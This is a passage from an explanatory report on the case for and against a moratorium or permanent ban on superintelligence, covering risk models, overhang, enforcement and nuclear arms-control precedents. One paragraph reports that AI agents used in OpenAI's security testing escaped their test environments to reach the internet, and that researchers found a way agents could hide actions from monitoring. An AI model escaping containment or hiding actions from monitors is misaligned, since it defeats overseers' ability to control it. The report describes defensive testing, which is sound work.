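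The number of future people makes no difference in Jones's basic model. They would all gain from growth and all lose from extinction, so doubling their number doubles both the gain and the loss. This is compatible with *Astronomical Waste*, which compares different choices. Bostrom considers delaying a technology that people could still have later, whereas people in Jones's basic model who give up AI lose the growth it would bring permanently. Jones's result is therefore more relevant to a permanent ban than to a moratorium. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) allows the economy to grow even without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

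Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that whether faster technological progress makes extinction less likely depends on the source of the danger. State risk comes from living with existing technology, such as nuclear weapons. If all progress stopped, that risk would continue every year until it killed everyone. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Transition risk comes from developing something new, and if it is the only danger, complete stagnation is the safest course. ASI would presumably bring a large transition risk and, if it were aligned, reduce state risk afterwards.

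They also argue that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so extinction risk could rise for a while and then fall. In their main example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Cutting ASI risk from 20 to 19 per cent would do roughly as much good, and safety research that reduced the risk by 5 per cent a year would achieve that in one year. So even if their model is right, it gives only a weak reason to hurry towards ASI. The result also depends on governments making sensible trade-offs between safety and consumption, and the researchers say it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

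### Objections to both moral views

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the future is worth as much as *Astronomical Waste* suggests. The usual argument assumes a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk of extinction falls close to zero. If the risk instead stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity could expect about another 1,000 years, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 years, not 10 million. According to a *Summary* of his argument, he thinks the best reason to expect a safer future is that richer societies will pay for more protection. But he objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from consumption, when new technology is the more plausible cause, and that extra spending may not be enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands the criticism.

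An aligned ASI might end the time of perils. That would answer Thorstad, but it would also undermine the argument for a permanent ban for the sake of future generations, because if humanity has billions of years ahead only if it eventually builds ASI, that long future cannot be a reason never to build it.

A more basic objection to the impersonal view is that extinction would not deprive the unborn of anything, because they would never exist to miss it. The view can also require enormous sacrifices from people who do exist. The three billion deaths during a 46-year wait would count for very little next to a small fall in the risk of extinction. And if only total well-being matters, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Bostrom replies that his argument doesn't require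 pure utilitarianism, only that a large enough part of what matters adds up across people and doesn't shrink much with time.

The person-affecting view has equally awkward implications. Almost any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. Nobody in the 23rd century could say that today's policy had made them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. Taken strictly, the view would allow governments to bury nuclear waste in containers that they knew would leak in 200 years. It also implies that a child born next year doesn't count when we choose a launch date now, even though that child will count as much as anyone by that date.

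Most people probably care about both present and future people. If someone gives the two views equal weight and treats guaranteed success as equally good on each, the best wait is about 20 years, with the real death rate and the other numbers unchanged. Philosophers have not agreed on how to put the two views on one scale, and different weights would give a different answer. Still, 20 years is a long moratorium, and the calculation behind it counts the people who would die during the wait.

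### The further premises of a permanent ban

In the timing model, waiting 46 years is very different from waiting for ever. If the background risk never falls to zero, humanity will certainly die out eventually without ASI. Launching ASI with a 90 per cent chance of disaster would then be better than never launching it, provided nobody could make it any safer. Someone who counts future generations and still wants a permanent ban has to reject part of this model.

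One way is to argue that humanity could become safe without ASI. If the chance of long-run survival without ASI were, for illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 65 per cent, a permanent ban would be the better choice only if nobody could ever get the ASI risk below 35 per cent. If life without ASI would be half as good as life with it, the risk would have to stay above about two-thirds for a ban to be better. Yudkowsky thinks the risk with today's methods is close to 100 per cent, which is above both thresholds, but he expects that people could eventually find better methods.

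Opponents of a permanent ban sometimes call the ban itself an existential catastrophe, because it would deny humanity most of what it could have become. It may meet the definition, but only if humanity could not fulfil that potential by slower means. Bostrom's huge estimates of the number of future people depend on settling other stars, and he does not argue that this requires superintelligence. If human scientists needed an extra ten thousand years to make it possible, the loss would be negligible by his accounting, as long as humanity survived the delay.

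A supporter of a permanent ban could also say that even an aligned ASI would be a disaster, because it would lead to a lasting dictatorship or leave humans with no real say in their own future. The model can include these outcomes in *p*. They would justify a moratorium until somebody found a way to prevent them, and a permanent ban only if nobody ever could.

A moratorium could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom warns that each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to delay the launch. In the example with a 0.1 per cent background risk, waiting 46 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 94 per cent. If never building ASI would mean losing everything, the moratorium is worth starting only when the chance that it never ends is below about 15 per cent. If humanity could achieve half as much without ASI, the limit rises to about 31 per cent.

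## How could a moratorium make things worse?

Someone can think the world should wait before building ASI and still oppose a moratorium, because stopping might create its own dangers. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or just a campaign for one, could backfire, from a recession to political extremism. Most of the serious ones involve progress that builds up and then comes all at once, work that moves to less careful people, enforcement that turns into tyranny, or bad timing.

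How much each danger matters depends on who stops development. Bostrom compares a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, a moratorium in one country, and an international prohibition.

| Danger | One company stops | One country stops | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused chips and algorithms pile up | Hardly, since rivals use them | Partly | Most |
| Work moves to less careful developers | Yes | Yes | Only to secret projects and countries outside the agreement |
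| Enforcers gain too much power | No | Somewhat | Most |
| The pause never ends | Unlikely, since rivals catch up | Possible | Most likely |
| Safety researchers lack newer models | For weeks or months | Possibly for years | Possibly for decades |

Critics often object that a pause would send the work abroad, and also that it would need something like a world government. Each can be a good objection to one kind of pause, but they can't both fully apply to the same one.

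### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of chips, algorithms or data that builds up during a moratorium and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the moratorium ends. Suppose governments banned training runs larger than today's but left chip makers and researchers alone. Chips would keep getting cheaper. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. Algorithms would also keep improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If both trends continued, the same training budget would go much further once the ban ended.

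| Length of the ban | Gain from cheaper chips | Gain from better algorithms | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 243 times | About 970 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | About 59,000 times | About 945,000 times |

By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 had three years earlier. After a five-year ban, a company could make a much bigger jump in its first training run. Developers would normally build several generations of models in between and learn from how each one failed. After the ban, they might go straight from a model that people know well to one that could take over. MIRI's argument about irreversible failure assumes this kind of sudden jump.

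The table probably exaggerates the jump. Developers often find out whether a new algorithm works by trying it in a large training run, and investors pay for chip factories because they expect customers. But under a ban on training alone, people would still want chips to run existing models, and those models could still help with research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

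Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a small test of the overhang argument, because the company let smaller-scale research continue. Amodei expects that research to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If he is right, an overhang builds up during a pause, but more slowly than AI would have advanced without the pause.

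An overhang also doesn't leave the world with more capable AI than it would have had without a moratorium, because the same chips and algorithms would have gone into new models sooner. The harm comes from how fast AI advances once the moratorium ends. So an overhang makes a moratorium worse than no moratorium only if safety researchers learn less during the ban than they would have learned from the models it prevented.

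A moratorium can also restrict the computing power and research advances that would otherwise build up. Scher and colleagues want a legal ban on research that advances towards ASI, and inspectors to check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. They think limits on compute would fail without these measures, partly because a single invention can bring years of progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven. Somebody might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need.

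If the research ban worked perfectly, the ten-year overhang in the table would shrink from about 945,000 times to 16 times. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves the remaining overhang because it tracks new chips but lets factories keep making them. A stricter agreement would dismantle the chips and the supply chain, so a country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise between effectiveness and what governments might accept.

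Even the milder version would do harm. Its proponents call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and concede that industry and financial markets would suffer. Bostrom worries that a recession would make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. The market's reaction to Anthropic's delay does not show how it would react to a halt of several decades. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, but the company was still selling its products, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

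Governments could also end the ban in steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A regulator could similarly raise the limit on training runs gradually. But if research had continued during the ban, unused advances would have built up. A regulator who then let AI advance only at its old pace would never clear this backlog, because new research would add to it just as fast.

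### Work that moves elsewhere

If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, a pause can raise the risk. Suppose an ASI from a careful company would have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and one from a careless rival 30 per cent, and safety research cuts each risk by a twentieth of its current value every year. If the careful company drops out and the rival finishes two years after the careful company would have, the risk is 27 per cent instead of 15. The rival would have to finish more than 13 years later for the risk to fall to 15 per cent.

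This example assumes that the careful company would have finished first and that its care would halve the danger. Someone who agrees with MIRI that today's methods would produce a lethal ASI no matter who used them can reject the second assumption and welcome any delay.

Researchers could move to countries without a moratorium, or stay at home and rent chips in those countries over the internet. A government could also exempt its own armed forces. Bostrom expects this to lead to more destructive uses of AI, less openness, a greater danger of coups and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A government would be most tempted to make this exemption if its country stopped alone, since its rivals' armed forces would still be working on AI.

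An international prohibition without a military exemption would avoid most of this, but it might drive some states to work in secret. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities run by governments probably don't exist yet but could appear once leaders understand the strategic importance of ASI. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. A big secret programme would have to recruit from this group without anyone noticing. Bostrom adds that countries might come into conflict merely by accusing one another of cheating.

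The companies' pauses in 2026 were too short to test how much work would move elsewhere. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks in August, while smaller runs continued. Even then, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

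A company that stops for six weeks gives its rivals little time to get ahead, but it also gains little time for alignment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, US developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Resuming would limit how much work a failed pause could send elsewhere, but it also means a national pause would probably be short unless other countries joined.

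### The power to enforce a ban

The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. Governments would also interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. These rules would affect companies and universities but very few people at home.

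That would change if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After five years it would be about a fifteenth of a chip, roughly the power of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. So a long moratorium that left research free would eventually have to cover computers in people's homes or stop working. Restricting tens of thousands of researchers is less intrusive, though it still limits what people may study and publish.

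Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism. Some opponents of a pause go further and argue that a global authority could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. For that to happen, an agency that tracks chips would also have to gain power over institutions such as armies, courts and elections. Scher and colleagues reply that the US government already controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These powers have not ended American democracy, but they did not have to cover a technology as widely useful as computing.

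The draft agreement would be run by an Executive Council, kept small so that it can act quickly, with the United States and China as its first members. These two governments, one of them a one-party state, would decide how much computing everyone else could do, and no outside body could easily overrule them.

Supporters of a moratorium think going without one would be worse. On the current path, a private company would probably build ASI with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. If the ASI obeyed them, they could have economic and military power that nobody could match. An agency that enforced a moratorium by counting chips would have no comparable power.

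But a moratorium only postpones this danger, because somebody would still control the ASI built afterwards. Suppose that building ASI now carries a 10 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship and that ten years of political preparation would halve it. On these grounds alone, the moratorium would be worthwhile only if enforcing it added less than about five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If governments wasted the ten years, the original risk would remain and enforcement would add to it. A permanent ban would remove the danger from whoever controlled the ASI, but enforcement would have to continue for ever.

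The risk is lowest if the enforcers have narrow powers, answer to several countries and work openly. Starting while frontier training still needs thousands of chips also helps, since a few large data centres are much easier to police than millions of computers.

### Too early, too late or for ever

Alignment researchers need AI systems to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. Opponents of a moratorium fear that it would bring those conditions back.

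That argument was stronger in 2023, when a freeze would have left researchers with GPT-4. Researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and used teams of AI agents to test its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from their test environments and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

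The September pause also supports Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful once developers have the real system to work with. But OpenAI mainly repaired security holes, which is easier than giving a model the right goals. During a halt of several decades, though, researchers might learn all they could from the models of 2026 and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones.

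One remedy is to exempt safety work. In August OpenAI moved safety and alignment research back onto its new secure systems before other work. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff can use a new model for security and safety research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Exempting alignment research is a problem because it can also make AI more capable. For example, training models on people's preferences made them better behaved but also much more useful. Tech Trenches, a personal blog, complains that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A public body could decide instead, though researchers would then have to wait for its permission.

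A pause could also come too early politically. Bostrom fears that people would think it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. He also thinks that ignored warnings could discredit those who gave them if no catastrophe followed. The open letter of March 2023 is a partial test of this second concern. AI companies ignored its call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe came, yet by 2026 politicians had proposed bans and the heads of the leading companies wanted limits. The Business Times reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI now argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

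OpenAI paused in August and was still able to pause again in September, but both pauses were short and followed alarming incidents. A government that froze a whole industry for five years before anything had gone badly wrong might find it much harder to do so a second time.

Scher and colleagues worry more about stopping too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the computers that could run it as well as those that could train another. Developers also have to keep thieves from copying its weights, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model. So the late pause Bostrom prefers would give researchers a better system to study but might need more intrusive enforcement.

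A badly designed pause could sacrifice a great deal and achieve nothing. Bostrom calls this "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risks. The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its delay was real, since no outsider saw the original November date. It accepts that some date moved, because Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. An official moratorium would need better evidence that companies were complying.

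Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge of a launch could keep postponing it, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a minute later. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, but it had competitors.

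A moratorium that depends on meeting a condition can last a few years or several decades. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the ban was still in force in 2025. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then lifted the pause in 2017 after adopting a review process. Officials could meet the condition for the virus research largely by writing rules, whereas California's required solving a hard technical and political problem.

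Scher and colleagues suggest conditions more like California's: several years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on an ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build it. World leaders might add solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Each condition is reasonable, but the longer the list, the more likely that some item will never be met to everyone's satisfaction.

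Governments could instead set the moratorium to expire every few years unless they agreed to renew it. That would make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but a single powerful country could then end the moratorium by refusing to renew it, even if nobody had solved alignment.

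## What did efforts to restrain and abolish nuclear weapons achieve?

The closest precedent for refusing to build ASI dates from October 1949. Two months earlier the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and a group of US scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

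The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, considered an effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of its nine members attended, and none supported the effort. They thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they objected to the weapon itself. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it made a bigger explosion, so the bomb's power was limited only by what an aircraft could carry. A bomb carried by ship would have no practical limit. The committee expected each bomb to devastate hundreds of square miles, so using one would kill enormous numbers of civilians. The weapon had no known peaceful use. The committee also warned that the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it.

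Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", but in the next sentence they wrote of waiting until world opinion changed, so it is unclear whether they wanted a permanent ban or a moratorium. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer said they had told the Commission that their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

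The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to renounce it on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Fermi later said his view had been that one should try to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

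All eight knew that the Soviet Union might build the Super anyway. The majority argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from making their own, and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The same report urged the Commission to make more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the eight wanted their country to forgo a more powerful weapon while keeping one that was already powerful enough.

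The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the Commission told the president it could not settle the question alone. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he concluded that he had no choice. His government never offered the Soviets the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

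### What would waiting have cost?

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The explosion released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb.

The physicist Herbert York, who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his example. These are the dates he gave in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in 1975:

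| | First US hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| US restraint, worst plausible outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| US restraint, most probable outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In both imagined histories, the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms the Americans into starting a crash programme, which benefits from better computers and three more years of related research. Even in the worst case, the Americans finish within months of the Soviets. York thought a gap of that size would not have mattered, because a country usually takes several years after its first test to build a large stock of weapons. By November 1952 the United States also had an atomic bomb equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT, about as powerful as anything the Soviets had before 1955.

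In York's most probable case, the Soviets would have taken longer without the American test. They learned from it that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have contained clues to how that design worked. He thought the best outcome, in which the delay lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and able to negotiate, had much less than an even chance. But he thought that chance was worth a small risk.

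York had the advantage of hindsight, and nobody can test his dates. His argument is still hard to dismiss because it doesn't rely on Soviet goodwill. But it does assume that the United States had an adequate fallback, and the comparison with ASI is weakest there. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. A country that held back while its rival built an obedient ASI might not get the three years to catch up that the United States has in York's scenario.

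### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In 1946 the United States had also offered to give up the atomic bomb. The offer began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which consultants led by Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs, so they proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and other bomb materials. It would also run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could contribute to a weapon.

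Governments could still operate power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Fuel can't be denatured in this way, though scientists then believed it could. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order, banning nuclear weapons before establishing international controls.

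| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the UN would own | All bomb materials and every dangerous plant | Dangerous plants, while private companies could mine and refine | Nothing |
| What would happen first | Governments set up the Authority and begin sharing information | A survey of uranium and other resources, including the Soviet Union's | Countries ban atomic weapons |
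| When the US would give up its bombs | In the last stage, with no date | In the last stage | Within three months |
| How to deal with violators | Openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each country's own courts, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each plan required the other side to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would reveal their uranium resources while the Americans were still making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to go ahead. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs and then have to trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations.

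Zaidi and Dafoe identify a problem that changing the order of the steps could not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since several American generals and writers favoured a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening Moscow with atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan.

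Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin was committed to having his own bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

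Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. They think equal military power is one of the few changes that might have helped, because it would have made it easier to find a deal with matching concessions. The rivals are closer to equal in the case of ASI, since nobody has one to give up and the leading Chinese companies are only months behind the American ones. An agreement made before anyone builds an ASI would avoid the dispute over who disarms first, but not the conflict between openness and security.

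The episode is also encouraging because the US government formally proposed, less than a year after Hiroshima, that an international body own the most dangerous parts of the new atomic energy industry. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock of the bomb and of the war made such a radical proposal acceptable, but they warn that this is a single case. AI differs from early atomic energy in that private companies lead its development and businesses everywhere already use it.

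### Limiting the spread

Governments then turned to the more modest aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, since they had tested them before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations, and any member can leave with three months' notice.

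In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the original five, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six countries, counting Israel, are thought to have built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Only four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

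The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have the bomb. Kennedy's forecast may have been too gloomy, and many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. Some members did not keep their promise. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, including dozens that could probably afford them, which hardly anyone expected in 1963.

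South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had made six bombs by the end of the 1980s, when the danger that had led it to build them was fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was preparing to negotiate with the black majority. Workers dismantled the bombs in secret, South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk told the public about them two years later.

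Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. They had about 3,400 long-range warheads on their territory, more than half of them in Ukraine, and thousands of shorter-range weapons. By the end of 1996 they had sent all of these to Russia. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn its share into a usable arsenal. Ukraine received reactor fuel, financial help and a written assurance from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders.

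Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Whether Ukraine could have kept the weapons is debatable, but any government considering disarmament now knows that the assurance did not protect Ukraine. Belarus has since moved away from disarmament, and it and Russia have repeatedly claimed that Russian nuclear weapons are back on Belarusian territory.

The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review it, but they have not agreed on a final document since 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference ended without one on 22 May 2026, after four weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence that said Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it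 and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection.

By then diplomats had already dropped much of the text's substance. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had removed the call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals and deleted every mention of North Korea's programme.

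Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022. That is a fair reading of how the talks ended, since a final document needs unanimous approval and one dispute can block it. The treaty remains in force, but the conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Countries without nuclear weapons have also long complained that the five nuclear-weapon states are not disarming, which was their side of the bargain.

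### Fewer warheads, but no longer fewer usable ones

Reductions went much further than abolitionists of the early 1980s could have expected. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. The 2026 figure comes from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes the most widely used count.

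The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made nearly all of these cuts. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The START I treaty of 1991 reduced their long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 18 inspections of the other's sites a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Both countries also retired thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

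These cuts were easier than abolition because both sides had far more weapons than they needed. Neither gave up the ability to destroy the other. About 4,000 warheads are still on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and more than 2,000 of those are on high alert.

The remaining progress also depends partly on which warheads are counted. The total fell by 54 during 2025, but only because Russia and the United States were scrapping retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the number available for use at 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier. The table gives SIPRI's (2026) estimates of each country's usable warheads.

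| | January 2025 | January 2026 | What is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | New missiles that can carry more warheads each |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | Modernisation, with pressure to load more warheads on existing launchers |
| China | 600 | 620 | The fastest expansion, with hundreds of missiles now in new silos |
| France | 290 | 290 | An increase that President Macron ordered in March 2026 |
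| Britain | 225 | 225 | A higher ceiling on warheads, which it announced in 2021 |
| India | 180 | 190 | Missiles that can reach all of China |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | More bomb material and new delivery systems |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | New construction at its nuclear research centre |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | Enough material for at least 30 more |

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest arsenals. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits temporarily, but Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. China is reluctant to join because its arsenal is much smaller. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia's spokesman said in October that Russia wants British and French weapons to count in future talks.

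Mutual inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. The pandemic halted them in 2020, and they did not resume after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is better than saying nothing, but it sets no limits on warheads.

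### Zero

The two largest nuclear powers came closest to agreeing on abolition in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile defences to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Many of their advisers were relieved because they believed nuclear deterrence kept the peace.

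Countries without nuclear weapons later pursued a ban on their own. In July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined.

All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the treaty, as did the NATO members and other allies that rely on American nuclear protection, including Japan. So the treaty mostly binds countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties helped to do for chemical weapons and landmines. The treaty is too new to rule that out, but the nuclear-armed states have been enlarging their arsenals since it took effect.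 A treaty against ASI that the United States and China refused to sign would have the same weakness.

### How much of this applies to ASI?

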